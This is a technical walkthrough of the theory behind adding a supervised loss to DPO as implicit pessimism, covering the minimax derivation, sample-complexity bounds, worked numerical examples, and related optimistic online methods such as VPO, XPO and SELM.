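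Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, subtract a reference term for the same reason.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give an example in which the reward is a weighted sum of two features, with values (1, 1) for one response and (1, 0) for the other. The first feature is the same for both, so comparing them can reveal only the weight on the second. The uncertainty about the first response's reward can then be arbitrarily large, while the uncertainty about the difference between the two rewards stays bounded. Zhu and colleagues suggest subtracting the feature vector that is most common in the data. Liu and colleagues' theory correspondingly requires the preference data to cover the baseline, which makes the chosen responses a natural candidate.

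Subtracting a baseline also changes what pessimism means, because F falls both when the rewards of the policy's responses go down and when the rewards of the baseline's responses go up. The objective is therefore pessimistic about everything relative to the baseline and optimistic about the baseline itself. If the baseline consists of chosen responses, the worst-case reward model also favors any bad ones among them.

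### Exchanging the maximum and the minimum

Solving the maximin problem directly would mean searching for the worst reward model for every policy under consideration. Liu and colleagues therefore exchange the order and solve the minimax problem:

min over r of max over π of F(π, r)

This is much easier because the maximum over π has a known formula. But the exchange needs justification. The choice made second can depend on the first, so the minimax value is at least the maximin value and can be higher.

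The two are equal under a theorem that Ky Fan proved in 1953. It requires F to be concave in the policy, which holds because the policy enters through an average and a negative KL divergence. It also requires the class of reward models to be compact and F to be "convex-like" in r. This means that for any two reward models and any weighted average of their F values, the class must contain a model whose F is no higher than that average for every policy. A convex class, such as rewards that are linear in fixed features, satisfies this condition because r enters F through linear terms and a convex loss. This argument does not settle whether a class of neural networks satisfies it.

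Even when the two problems have equal values, solving one may not solve the other. Suppose a policy can answer only c or d, the baseline's reward is fixed at zero, and the rewards of c and d can be any two non-negative numbers that add up to 1. All of these rewards fit the data equally well, and there is no KL penalty. A policy that splits evenly between c and d averages 0.5 under every allowed reward, and every other policy has a lower worst-case average. The minimax problem's solution is the reward that gives c and d 0.5 each. Under that reward every policy averages 0.5, so choosing any policy that is optimal for it could produce the one that always answers c, whose worst case is zero.

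The KL penalty removes the ambiguity because each reward model then has exactly one optimal policy, the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β). If the reference policy splits evenly between c and d and the reward model scores them equally, the only optimal policy is also an even split.

For the general proof, let v be the common value of the minimax and maximin problems, r̂ the minimax solution, and π̂ the maximin solution. No policy scores above v under r̂. Since π̂ scores at least v under every reward model, it scores exactly v under r̂ and is optimal for r̂. Only one policy is optimal for r̂, so π̂ is that policy.

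Liu and colleagues write π_ref for the baseline in one formula of this argument but π_base in the accompanying lemma. The exchange works either way, because the baseline's term is linear in r and does not contain π.

### Where the log Z terms go

With r held fixed, the part of F that depends on the policy is η times the usual objective, E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref). Its maximum is β log Z(x), and the policy that reaches it is π_r. Putting this value into the minimax problem leaves a minimization over r alone:

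min over r of { η · E_base[β log Z(x) − r(x, y₀)] + L_reward(r) }

Here y₀ is a response from the baseline. To remove Z(x), which is too large a sum to compute, Liu and colleagues use the same substitution as DPO:

r(x, y₀) = β log(π_r(y₀ | x)/π_ref(y₀ | x)) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this into the bracket gives

β log Z(x) − r(x, y₀)
= β log Z(x) − β log(π_r(y₀ | x)/π_ref(y₀ | x)) − β log Z(x)
= −β log π_r(y₀ | x) + β log π_ref(y₀ | x)

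The two log Z terms cancel. The last term contains only the fixed reference policy and the baseline, so training cannot change it, and Liu and colleagues drop it without comment. In L_reward, the log Z terms of the two responses in each pair also cancel, as in DPO, so L_reward becomes the DPO loss.

Nothing in the expression now depends on r except through π_r, so a developer can minimize over the policy directly. The loss is

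ηβ · E_base[−log π(y₀ | x)] + L_DPO

When the chosen responses are the baseline, this objective is DPO plus a supervised term with weight λ = ηβ, where η comes from the worst-case penalty and β from the formula that converts policies into rewards.

This derivation needs two cancellations, one more than DPO, and the second depends on the baseline. If Liu and colleagues had left out the baseline, the bracket would contain only β log Z(x). Adding a constant to all the rewards changes β log Z(x) but not π_r, so the term could not be written as a function of the policy.

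A supervised loss may seem an odd result, since the derivation set out to lower the rewards of poorly supported responses and never mentioned imitation. The link is that probabilities add up to one. The quantity β log Z(x) − r(x, y₀) measures how much better the optimal policy does than the baseline response, after paying the KL penalty. Its derivative with respect to the reward of any response y, averaged over the baseline, is

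π_r(y | x) − π_base(y | x)

Minimizing the penalty thus lowers the reward of every response to which the policy gives more probability than the baseline does, and raises the reward of those to which it gives less. Lowering the reward of an unseen response shrinks its share of Z(x), and the probability it loses goes to the other responses, including the baseline responses, in proportion to what they already had. Conversely, baseline responses can become more probable only if others become less so. The penalty therefore equals the negative log-probability of the baseline responses, up to the constant term.

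### The derivation in numbers

This example takes its reference probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 from Liu and colleagues' illustration. We chose the other numbers for convenience, including β = 1 and η = 0.1. The data contain one pair, in which a beat b, and a is the baseline. To isolate what happens to the unseen response c, we fix the rewards of a and b at 1 and 0 and let the reward of c range from 0 to 2. Every reward model in this class predicts that a beats b with probability σ(1), about 73%, so the misfit L_reward is always 0.3133.

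Start with a reward model that gives c a score of 2, above a. Then

Z = 0.45 · e¹ + 0.45 · e⁰ + 0.1 · e² = 1.223 + 0.450 + 0.739 = 2.412

Dividing each of the three parts by 2.412 gives the optimal policy, which assigns 50.7% to a, 18.7% to b and 30.6% to c. Its average reward under this model is 1.120 and its KL divergence from the reference is 0.239. The difference, 0.881, equals log Z. Repeating this with lower rewards for c gives the table.

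| r(c) | β log Z | β log Z − r(a) | π(a) | π(b) | π(c) | −log π(a) | Combined loss, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8805 | −0.1195 | 50.7% | 18.7% | 30.6% | 0.6790 | 0.3812 |
| 1 | 0.6653 | −0.3347 | 62.9% | 23.1% | 14.0% | 0.4638 | 0.3596 |
| 0 | 0.5728 | −0.4272 | 69.0% | 25.4% | 5.6% | 0.3713 | 0.3504 |

The penalty before substitution (third column) and the supervised loss (seventh column) differ by 0.7985 in every row. This is −log 0.45, the constant that Liu and colleagues drop. The DPO loss is 0.3133 in every row because the ratio of π(a) to π(b) never changes, so DPO alone cannot distinguish the three policies. The combined loss differs among them and is lowest when c has a reward of zero.

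The maximin problem has the same answer. For every policy, the worst-case reward model in this class is the one with r(c) = 0, and the best policy against that model is the one in the bottom row. With true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, as in the original illustration, that policy earns an average reward of 0.82. The policy in the top row averages 0.60, below the reference policy's 0.675.

If a's and b's rewards could also vary between 0 and 2, the comparison and the penalty would both push a's reward up to 2 and b's down to 0, and the probability of a would rise to about 86%. With no limits on the rewards, that probability approaches 1, which is the solution Liu and colleagues give for their illustration.

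### What "implicit" and "adversarial" mean

The subtitle of Liu and colleagues' paper calls the supervised loss "implicitly an adversarial regularizer". "Adversarial" refers to the minimization over r, which picks the reward model that makes the policy look worst, not to attackers or hostile annotators. The Bradley-Terry model is still assumed to describe the labels correctly, and the worst case is limited by how well a reward model explains them. In their NeurIPS abstract, Liu and colleagues describe the penalty more plainly, writing that it "pessimistically biases the uncertain rewards".

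The adversary is implicit because it needs no separate network. As in DPO, one network represents both the reward model and its optimal policy, so a gradient step on the combined loss changes both. In a generative adversarial network, by contrast, developers train two networks against each other in alternating steps. The formula for π_r already gives the optimal policy for each reward model, so the only remaining search is for the worst-case reward, which ordinary training performs.

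The supervised loss adds almost no computation when the baseline consists of the chosen responses. Liu and colleagues note that it is then an intermediate quantity in computing the DPO loss, which already needs log π(y⁺ | x).

Under the theorem's conditions, a developer who adds the supervised term only to preserve formatting is also training against a worst-case reward model. This doesn't establish that pessimism is why the term helps when it does. A loss can have several correct interpretations, and the derivation would still hold if all the benefit came from keeping good answers probable.

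### Earlier methods that measure uncertainty explicitly

Pessimism was already established in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed dataset, and several groups applied it to preference data in 2023. Unlike the supervised term, their methods compute where the data are sparse.

Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They fit the weights θ̂ by maximum likelihood and then consider all the weight vectors within a certain distance of θ̂, with a distance that is stricter in directions the comparisons cover well. The value they assign to a policy is the lowest that any of these weight vectors gives it:

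J(π) = vᵀθ̂ − f · √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

Here v is the policy's average feature vector minus a reference vector, Σ is the covariance of the feature differences between compared responses (plus a small constant on its diagonal), and f is a width that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The second term is a penalty that is large when the policy's responses have features that rarely differ between the compared responses.

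They also prove that some such correction is necessary. They construct a problem with four possible responses in which choosing the response with the highest fitted reward gives an expected reward at least 0.1 below that of the best response, however many comparisons the data contain. On the same problem, the pessimistic version's gap shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. This constructed case doesn't show how often the failure occurs in practice, but it does show that more data of the same kind won't always fix it.

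Zhan and colleagues drop the assumption of linear rewards. Their algorithm collects every reward model whose log-likelihood on the data is within a slack ζ of the best one and finds the policy with the highest worst-case value over that set. They state that finding this policy is computationally hard in general. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same approach as a two-level problem in which the reward model's parameters and the policy's parameters depend on each other. Changing the policy can change which reward model is worst.

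Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, take the KL-regularized objective as the goal and subtract an uncertainty penalty from the estimated reward. They argue that without this pessimism, methods such as DPO are guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the comparisons cover all possible prompts and responses, which is infeasible for text. They build the penalty into both DPO and reinforcement learning. Their analysis, like that of Zhu and colleagues, assumes linear rewards. Liu and colleagues instead measure success by the average true reward, without subtracting a KL penalty.

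The maximin objective most closely resembles a variant that Zhan and colleagues mention as a practical substitute for their algorithm. The variant uses a Lagrange multiplier to replace the hard limit on misfit with a penalty. Dividing F by η gives the misfit a weight of 1/η, which acts as the multiplier. Liu and colleagues point out that Zhan and colleagues gave no guarantee for the variant, and that it lacks the KL term on which the closed form depends. They add the KL term and bound how far the learned policy can fall short of any policy that the data cover well.

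The confidence set narrows automatically as evidence accumulates, but the soft penalty does not tighten in the same way. If a beat b in 3 of 4 comparisons and the slack is ζ = 2, Zhan and colleagues' set contains reward models that put a's chance of winning as low as 27%. If a won 300 of 400, the lowest value is 70.5%. In the soft version with a single prompt, the worst-case win rate stays within η of 75% in both cases, because L_reward is an average and does not grow with the number of comparisons. Liu and colleagues' theory compensates by making η smaller for larger datasets, but this adjustment is lost if η stays at 0.005 for every dataset.

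In return, the supervised term can be used with a neural network without modification. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly implementable when the reward is a neural network, and they suggest heuristics instead. One is the KL penalty, which they count as a form of pessimism, and on that view DPO needs no further term.

Liu and colleagues disagree, and the worked example supports them. In the top row of the table, the KL penalty applies in full, yet c still rises from 10% to 30.6%. Raising β moves the policy back toward the reference and its average true reward toward 0.675, but no value of β raises that average above 0.676 while the reward model scores c too high. Lowering the reward of c to zero, with β unchanged, raises the average to 0.82.

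## What the sample guarantee requires and how far practice departs from it

Liu and colleagues prove that the policy solving their maximin problem has an average true reward not far below that of any policy the preference data cover well. They extend this result to DPO with a supervised term by exchanging the maximum and the minimum. Both steps need assumptions, several of which do not hold for language models.

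### The bound

Let J(π) be the average true reward of a policy π, N the number of preference pairs, and R an upper limit on rewards, which all lie between 0 and R. Let K = log(𝒩/δ), where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails and 𝒩 is the number of reward models needed to approximate every model in the class to within a very small error. A richer class has a larger K. The theorem sets

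η = √(24K/N) / (1 + e^R)² and β = 1/√N

With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy π̂ then satisfies, for every covered policy π,

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ [ √6 · (1 + e^R)² · (C² + 1) · √K + 4 KL(π ‖ π_ref) ] / (4√N)

The coverage coefficient C of π measures how wrong a reward model can be about π while still being nearly right about the pairs in the data. For any reward model r, let Δ(r) be its root-mean-square error, over the data distribution, on the reward gap between the two responses in a pair. Let D(r) be the amount by which r understates π's advantage over the baseline. C is the largest value of D(r)/Δ(r) over the class of reward models, or zero if no model in the class understates that advantage.

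Suppose the baseline always answers a, a fraction q of the pairs compare a with b, and the other pairs carry no information about b. The policy that always answers b then has C = 1/√q. C is 1 if every pair compares a with b, and 10 if one pair in a hundred does. In the second case, keeping the coverage part of the bound the same size takes 10,000 times as much data. If no pair involves c, and the class lets the reward of c vary freely, C is infinite for any policy that sometimes answers c, so the theorem gives no guarantee against that policy.

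C is zero when π is the baseline itself, because a policy's advantage over itself is zero under every reward model. With the chosen responses as the baseline, the theorem therefore guarantees a policy as good as one that reproduces them, up to the remaining terms.

### Why it holds

The maximin policy π̂ has the highest worst-case score F, so its worst case is at least as good as that of π. The true reward r* is one of the models that the minimization can pick, so the worst-case score of π̂ is no higher than its score under r*. Combining these two facts and dividing by η gives

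J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ max over r of { D(r) − (L_reward(r) − L_reward(r*))/η } + β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

A reward model that understates π by a lot must also get some comparisons wrong, provided that the data cover π. With high probability, every r in the class satisfies

L_reward(r) − L_reward(r*) ≥ 2κ² Δ(r)² − 3K/N

where κ = 1/(1 + e^R)² is a lower limit on the slope of the logistic function, which converts errors in win rates into errors in rewards. Setting r to the best-fitting model shows that the true reward fits the data almost as well as any model does, with an excess misfit of at most 3K/N. Since D(r) is at most C · Δ(r), the expression in braces is at most CΔ − 2κ²Δ²/η + 3K/(ηN). Its largest value over Δ leaves

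C²η/(8κ²) + 3K/(ηN) + β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Increasing η raises the first term because it lets the worst-case reward model fit the data less well, while decreasing η raises the second by amplifying the effect of sampling noise in the comparisons. The theorem's η makes both terms shrink as 1/√N. Dividing it by C would make the bound grow linearly in C instead of quadratically, but C depends on the policy one hopes to match, which nobody knows in advance.

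The third term grows with β, so the bound alone is a reason to make β as small as possible. In this proof, all the protection comes from the reward penalty. The KL penalty gives the closed form and ensures the unique optimal policy that the exchange depends on.

### What the assumptions demand of a neural network

The proof assumes the adversary can choose the true reward r*, so the reward class must contain it. Otherwise, an approximation error remains no matter how much data is collected. The Bradley-Terry model must also describe the annotators, which fails if, for example, their preferences are circular. DPO makes the first requirement stricter because one network represents both the reward and its optimal policy. With β = 0.004, a reward gap of 0.1 between two answers corresponds to a shift of 25 in their log-odds, and the network must be able to represent shifts of that size wherever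 the true reward requires them.

Rewards must also stay between 0 and R. Ordinary DPO does not enforce this, since the implied reward β log(π/π_ref) has no lower limit. As R grows, κ shrinks toward zero and the bound becomes useless.

The theorem concerns the exact maximin solution over all policies with the same support as the reference policy. Liu and colleagues trained their models for one or two passes over the data with a stochastic optimizer, which does not guarantee a global minimum of the combined loss. The theorem does not analyze policies produced by stopping training early.

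The dataset must also cover the baseline. In their appendix, Liu and colleagues argue that it covers the chosen responses as long as the two responses in a pair are close enough in quality that either could win, because the dataset then contains responses like the chosen ones as both winners and losers. The argument is weaker for pairs that compare a strong model with a weak one, because the strong model wins nearly every time.

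Exchanging the maximum and minimum requires the reward class to be compact and convex-like, a condition that the theorem for the maximin policy does not need. Convex-like roughly means that the class contains a substitute for the average of any two of its models. This is generally not guaranteed for neural networks of a fixed size, because the average of two networks' outputs is usually not the output of another network of the same size.

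Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that this gap is serious in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They call the convexity condition unrealistic for language models and report a proof that, without this condition, DPO with a supervised term is not guaranteed to match the best covered policy. They analyze a version that computes the supervised term on samples from the reference policy.

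A small example, not taken from the paper, shows how the failure can happen. A policy can answer a, c or d, and the reference policy gives each answer probability 1/3. The baseline always answers a, whose reward is 0. The reward class has only two models, which fit the data equally well. One gives c a reward of 1 and d a reward of 0, and the other does the reverse. Let β be 0.1.

The maximin policy splits almost evenly between c and d and earns about 0.5 whichever model is true. The minimax problem selects one of the two models, and its optimal policy puts more than 99.9% on whichever of c and d that model scores higher. If the other model is true, this policy earns less than 0.0001. The even split is fully covered, with C = 0, because both models give it the same average. Yet minimizing the combined loss can produce a policy that earns half a point less than the even split, no matter how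 much data of this kind is added. Adding a third model that gives c and d 0.5 each would fix the problem.

The example and the result of Huang and colleagues are both worst cases. They show that the guarantee does not extend to arbitrary networks, but not how often a large network, which can represent many intermediate rewards, would fail this way.

### Putting numbers into the theorem

Liu and colleagues trained their Mistral model on about 60,000 prompts. With N = 60,000, the theorem's β is 0.0041. The table gives its η and the resulting bound without the KL term. That term adds about 0.04 for a policy whose KL divergence from the reference is 10. A gap in average reward cannot exceed R, so a bound above R is uninformative.

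| R | K | η | Bound at C = 0 | Bound at C = 1 | Bound at C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.0046 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.046 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 10.9 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.00014 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 35 |

The top row's η is close to the 0.005 that Liu and colleagues used, but the match is a coincidence of the inputs. With R = 1, an η of 0.005 requires a K of about 12, which at δ = 0.05 corresponds to a class of about 7,700 distinguishable reward models. A network with a million parameters, each rounded to one of ten values, has up to 10^1,000,000 settings. Using that count for 𝒩 gives a K of 2.3 million and an η of 2.2, at which the worst-case model would not have to fit the comparisons at all. This count overstates the complexity, because many settings produce nearly the same rewards, but it shows that η depends heavily on how the reward models are counted.

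R is just as uncertain. With R = 1, the best possible response beats the worst only 73% of the time. Raising R to 3 cuts η by a factor of 32.

The constants are also loose. The slope of the logistic function between −R and R is at least e^R/(1 + e^R)², which is e^R times larger than the κ in the proof. A second correction partly offsets this one. The proof takes the squared Hellinger distance between two win rates to be at least the square of their difference, but it can be as little as half that. Correcting both raises the η in the top row to 0.012 and lowers the bound at C = 1 from 0.22 to 0.12.

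Liu and colleagues chose η = 0.005 by comparing results on held-out data, not by deriving it from the theorem. They used it for both models, although the Gemma model's dataset had about 7,000 pairs, judging by its name. All else equal, the formula would make η about three times larger for that dataset. They also kept β at the same value as in their DPO runs, whereas the theorem ties it to the size of the dataset. The theorem supports using a positive weight that shrinks as data accumulate, but not a particular value.

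### What remains unproved

The guarantee limits how far the final policy's average true reward can fall below that of covered policies. It does not rule out quality rising and then declining during training, as it did in the experiments on overoptimization. It also does not show that adding the supervised term beats plain DPO on a given dataset, because it sets no lower limit on plain DPO's shortfall.

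It also leaves the likelihood of the chosen responses free to fall. A different and simpler argument does limit the fall. The DPO loss starts at log 2 and can never go below zero, so as long as the combined loss over the training data is no higher than at the start, the average log-probability of the anchor responses cannot have dropped by more than

log 2 / λ

At λ = 1 the limit is 0.69, which is tight. With η = 0.005 and β = 0.1, λ is 0.0005 and the limit is about 1,400, far larger than the drops of tens of points that Liu and colleagues plot. So when the term keeps likelihood from falling at such small weights, the effect must come from the gradients rather than from this limit.

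The policy may also end up worse than the reference model it started from. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) construct a problem with three responses in which the reference model is already the best available policy and the data cover its best response poorly. By chance, annotators may mark that response as rejected. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that the trained policy loses more than 0.1 in average true reward with probability at least about 10%, for every weight on the supervised term and any number of pairs. DPO and three other methods fail in the same way.

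This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues' theorem, because the data hardly cover the initial model. The problem matters in practice because developers often train on pairs that came from other models. The supervised term then pulls the model toward the preferred answers in those pairs, which is a poor safeguard if the initial model was better. As a remedy, Rashidinejad and Tian update the preference labels during training so that untrustworthy pairs lose their influence.

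Liu and colleagues extend their guarantee to new prompts by multiplying the bound by the largest ratio of a prompt's probability under the new distribution to its probability under the training distribution. To check that this ratio is moderate for two chat benchmarks, they project 1,536-dimensional embeddings of the prompts onto two dimensions and find that the benchmark prompts overlap with the training prompts. This is weak evidence, since prompts that are far apart in the full embedding space can overlap in the projection.

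### Whether a KL penalty is enough without pessimism

Huang and colleagues argue that KL regularization is too weak to supply enough pessimism. If it were strong enough, the supervised term would be redundant in theory. They measure coverage, when the pairs come from the reference policy, by the average of π/π_ref over responses drawn from π. If a policy puts half its probability on a response to which the reference policy gives 1%, this measure is 25 and the KL divergence is 1.6. If the reference policy instead gives the response 0.01%, the data contain a hundredth as much information about it and the measure rises to 2,500, but the KL divergence rises only to 3.9.

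Their replacement, χPO, changes the implied reward in DPO from β log z to β(z + log z), where z = π/π_ref. Suppose β = 0.1, one response has z = 1, and another has an implied reward one point higher. The second response then has a z of about 22,000 under DPO and about 9 under χPO. They prove that with this change the policy can compete with any policy the data cover, without requiring a convex class. The proof assumes that the pairs come from the reference policy. Rashidinejad and Tian show that without this assumption χPO can fail too, at least for β up to 1/3.

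The same work proves that DPO, which has the KL penalty but no supervised term, can put heavy weight on a bad response that wins a single comparison by luck, even when the data cover the good responses well. The policy then falls more than 0.15 short of the best one with a probability of at least about 10%. The result does not cover DPO with a supervised term, which fits the idea that the term guards against rare bad responses that look good but does little for rare good responses that look bad.

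In *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, Cen and colleagues analyze an objective closely related to Liu and colleagues' and also obtain a 1/√N rate. They assume rewards that are linear in known features, which satisfies the convexity condition. But their bound also includes a term that measures how poorly the data cover the learned policy, squared and divided by √N. If the learned policy strays in a feature direction that never varies within a pair, this term can grow like √N, in which case the bound gets worse as data accumulate. The bound therefore gives weaker protection than a guarantee that depends only on the policy one wants to match.

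More recent theory is more favourable to the KL penalty. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) summarizes results in which the gap shrinks as 1/N, faster than 1/√N. These "fast rates" apply to average reward minus the KL penalty, not to the true reward alone. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) reports that, without pessimism, either the data must cover all policies or the number of samples needed includes a factor exponential in the inverse of the KL coefficient. With pessimism, the data need to cover only the target policy, and the factor is polynomial.

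The exponential factor arises because, when rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy can raise the probability of any response by at most a factor of e^(R/β). With R = β = 1 that factor is 2.7, so if the reference policy generated the data, it automatically covers the optimal policy. At the theorem's β of 0.004 the factor is about 10^106, and the KL penalty offers no useful protection. However, a large β keeps the policy close to the reference even where the data justify moving away.

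*Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) gives a fast rate without pessimism for Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action, in problems small enough to list every state and action. It concludes that fast rates don't require pessimism. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) studies a related setting where actions have random consequences, and leaves open whether pessimism is still needed when the KL coefficient is large. For preference data with noise added to protect individual annotators' labels, *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) still uses a pessimistic algorithm on fixed datasets and claims an optimal gap for it.

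When the anchor data come from the reference policy, the supervised term penalizes the forward divergence KL(π_ref ‖ π), so the 2026 work on forward KL is the most directly relevant. That paper regularizes with the same divergence, but its data contain observed rewards instead of comparisons, and it still adds explicit pessimism about the rewards to reach its fast rate. It describes the theory of forward-KL regularization as largely unclear. In Liu and colleagues' derivation, the pessimism comes from the supervised loss itself, and that step depends on the convexity condition.

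## The same derivation with the opposite sign for online learning

The guarantees for the supervised term apply to a fixed set of comparisons. Treating uncompared responses as bad is prudent there, because no later comparison will correct a mistake about them. If developers can collect new comparisons during training, it may be better to assume that uncompared responses are good, so that the model produces them and annotators can check them. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this optimism under uncertainty. Cen and colleagues derive both approaches from one objective, which they call value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO).

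### One objective with a sign

Let J*(r) be the highest value of the usual KL-regularized objective under a reward model r, which is β log Z(x) for each prompt.

VPO fits the reward model by minimizing

L_reward(r) − s · α · J*(r)

where α > 0 sets the strength of the second term. The sign s is +1 if new comparisons will arrive and −1 if the data are fixed. (L_reward is an average over pairs here. Cen and colleagues use a sum, so the α in their theory is larger by a factor equal to the number of pairs.) When several reward models explain the comparisons about equally well, s = +1 favors one under which some policy could do very well, and s = −1 favors one under which no policy could.

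Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the rewards, so J* needs a baseline, as Liu and colleagues' objective does. Cen and colleagues set it by allowing only rewards that average zero under a fixed distribution over responses, the calibration policy π_cal. Shifting a reward model to meet this condition changes neither its predictions nor its optimal policy.

The calibration policy also makes J* computable. DPO's substitution turns β log Z(x) into r(x, y) − β log(π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), which has the same value for every response y, so Cen and colleagues average it over responses from π_cal. The average of r is then zero by assumption, which leaves

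J*(r) = −β E_cal[log(π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))]
= β KL(π_cal ‖ π_r) − β KL(π_cal ‖ π_ref)

Training cannot change the last term. Up to that constant, J* is therefore β times the KL divergence from the calibration policy to the model, and the loss becomes

L_DPO + s · αβ · E_cal[log π(y | x)]

With s = −1, the objective is DPO plus a supervised term of weight λ = αβ that uses the calibration responses as anchor data. With s = +1, the same term lowers the probability of the calibration responses and is known in the literature as an exploration bonus.

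In the earlier numerical example, in which a beat b and nobody compared c, let the calibration policy always answer a. The offline sign then selects a reward of 0 for c, which gives a pessimistic policy, and the online sign selects a reward of 2, which gives an optimistic one. The pessimistic policy gets a higher average reward if c is worthless, but if the true reward of c is 2, the optimistic policy averages 1.21 and the pessimistic one 0.93. If the developer now draws two responses from the model and has them compared, the pair contains c and a different response 42% of the time under the optimistic policy and 11% of the time under the pessimistic one, so a developer using the optimistic policy finds out about c much sooner.

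### Why the bonus is harder to control than the supervised term

A supervised loss cannot fall below zero, but the online loss includes its negative, which has no lower limit. In the three-response example, halving both π(a) and π(b) leaves the DPO loss unchanged and lowers the bonus term by λ log 2, and this can be repeated forever. Without some restriction, training can therefore keep lowering the online loss by moving probability to responses outside the data. Cen and colleagues' proof restricts the size of the reward model's parameters, and practical versions use small weights and short training.

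The bonus also contains no measure of uncertainty. Adding α · J* to the objective raises the reward of a response at a rate proportional to π_r(y | x) − π_cal(y | x). If the calibration policy is the reference policy, this is zero for every response at the start of training. Once the preference loss has made some responses more likely, the bonus pushes further in the same direction. It pushes equally on two responses of equal probability, even if annotators have compared one a thousand times and the other never. Any correction has to come from the comparisons, since the preference loss from misjudging a response grows with the number of comparisons that include it.

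### Other choices of calibration policy

Two other groups arrived at nearly the same loss in May 2024. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (XPO; Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) uses the original reference policy for calibration. Each round, it draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, has the pair labelled, and retrains on all pairs so far, with a bonus that lowers the probability of the reference policy's responses.

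The justification for the bonus is a negative result about DPO without one. The result covers a problem with only two possible responses and β below about 0.087. For some reference policies, a version of DPO that collects one new pair per round from its own samples stays, with constant probability, at least 1/8 below the best achievable KL-regularized value for up to ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01. This happens because the reference policy rarely produces the better response, so annotators may never see it. The result does not apply at β = 0.1, a common setting in DPO experiments.

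With the bonus, Xie and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds, without a factor exponential in 1/β. Cen and colleagues prove a similar rate for rewards that are linear in known features, but their bound includes the factor exp(2C + C/β), where C limits the size of the reward parameters. This factor is about 160,000 when C = 1 and β = 0.1. Xie and colleagues' proof assumes that no policy in the class departs too far from the reference policy on any response, which also rules out the runaway described above. They note that the bonus makes the loss non-convex, so a training run may not find the solution the theorem describes, whereas Cen and colleagues' objective is convex in the reward for fixed data.

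*Self-Exploring Language Models* (SELM; Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reference policy after each round with the model just trained. That model generates one new response per prompt, which is ranked with the two in the original dataset. The best of the three becomes the chosen response and the worst the rejected one. The bonus lowers the probability of the new response even when that response ranks best, which works against the preference loss on those prompts. Zhihan Liu, Shenao Zhang and Zhaoran Wang worked on both SELM and the paper that derives the supervised term as pessimism.

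| Method | Data | Calibration responses | Their probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Fixed | Chosen responses | Raised |
| VPO on ARC-Challenge | Fixed | Correct answers | Raised |
| VPO on TL;DR | Growing | The policy's rejected responses | Lowered |
| XPO | Growing | Samples from the original reference policy | Lowered |
| SELM | Growing | Samples from the previous round's model | Lowered |

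Zhang and colleagues claim that their bonus explores selectively, whereas DPO favors unseen responses indiscriminately. The claim rests on a theorem that the bonus lowers the likelihood of responses drawn from the policy that minimizes the model's implied reward plus a KL penalty for diverging from the model. That policy is π · exp(−log(π/π_ref)), which simplifies to π_ref. The theorem therefore only restates that the bonus lowers the likelihood of the reference policy's responses, and it doesn't establish that the probability goes to better responses than under DPO.

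### Experiments with fixed data

Cen and colleagues first tried the offline sign on two small synthetic problems. One had ten responses with randomly drawn rewards, and the other had fifty responses with rewards linear in known features. The reference policy generated the comparisons and also served as the calibration policy. Over 50 runs, the pessimistic version stayed closer to the best policy than a plain maximum-likelihood fit at every dataset size they plotted.

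For language models they used ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They made three pairs from each training question, matching the correct answer with each incorrect one, and used the correct answers for calibration. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-2-13B-chat and Flan-T5-XL for 3,000 steps with DPO, IPO and pessimistic VPO, and measured accuracy on 1,172 test questions every 500 steps. They tried values of α from 0.01 to 10 and reported results for α = 1, with β at 0.1 for DPO. DPO's accuracy dropped markedly after 1,000 steps and kept falling, while VPO's held steady. VPO was the most accurate method on all three models, and its advantage was larger on larger models. They published the accuracies only as curves.

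This is good evidence that a supervised term can keep a long DPO run from degrading, but weak evidence that pessimism is the reason. The prompt asks for a single letter and the pairs cover every option, so every plausible answer was compared. DPO may have failed by moving probability from all four letters to other tokens, which a supervised loss on the correct letter would prevent directly.

### Experiments with new data

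In the synthetic problems, the optimistic version with a well-chosen α accumulated slightly larger losses than the plain fit over the first 100 rounds but smaller losses in the long run. Theory predicts this pattern, since exploration raises losses at first and lowers them later.

For the online test on language models, Cen and colleagues trained a small Google model, PaLM2-XXS, to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. A larger model, PaLM2-XS, compared pairs of new summaries throughout the 5,000 training steps, and the summaries it rejected served as the calibration responses. The baseline was DPO with the same kind of online feedback. They tried α = 0.01 and α = 0.1 and divided α by the square root of the number of steps taken, so it was about 70 times smaller by the end. VPO's win rate against the starting model fluctuated more than DPO's, especially at the larger α, but ended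 higher. In a direct comparison at step 5,000, VPO also beat online DPO, by more at the larger α.

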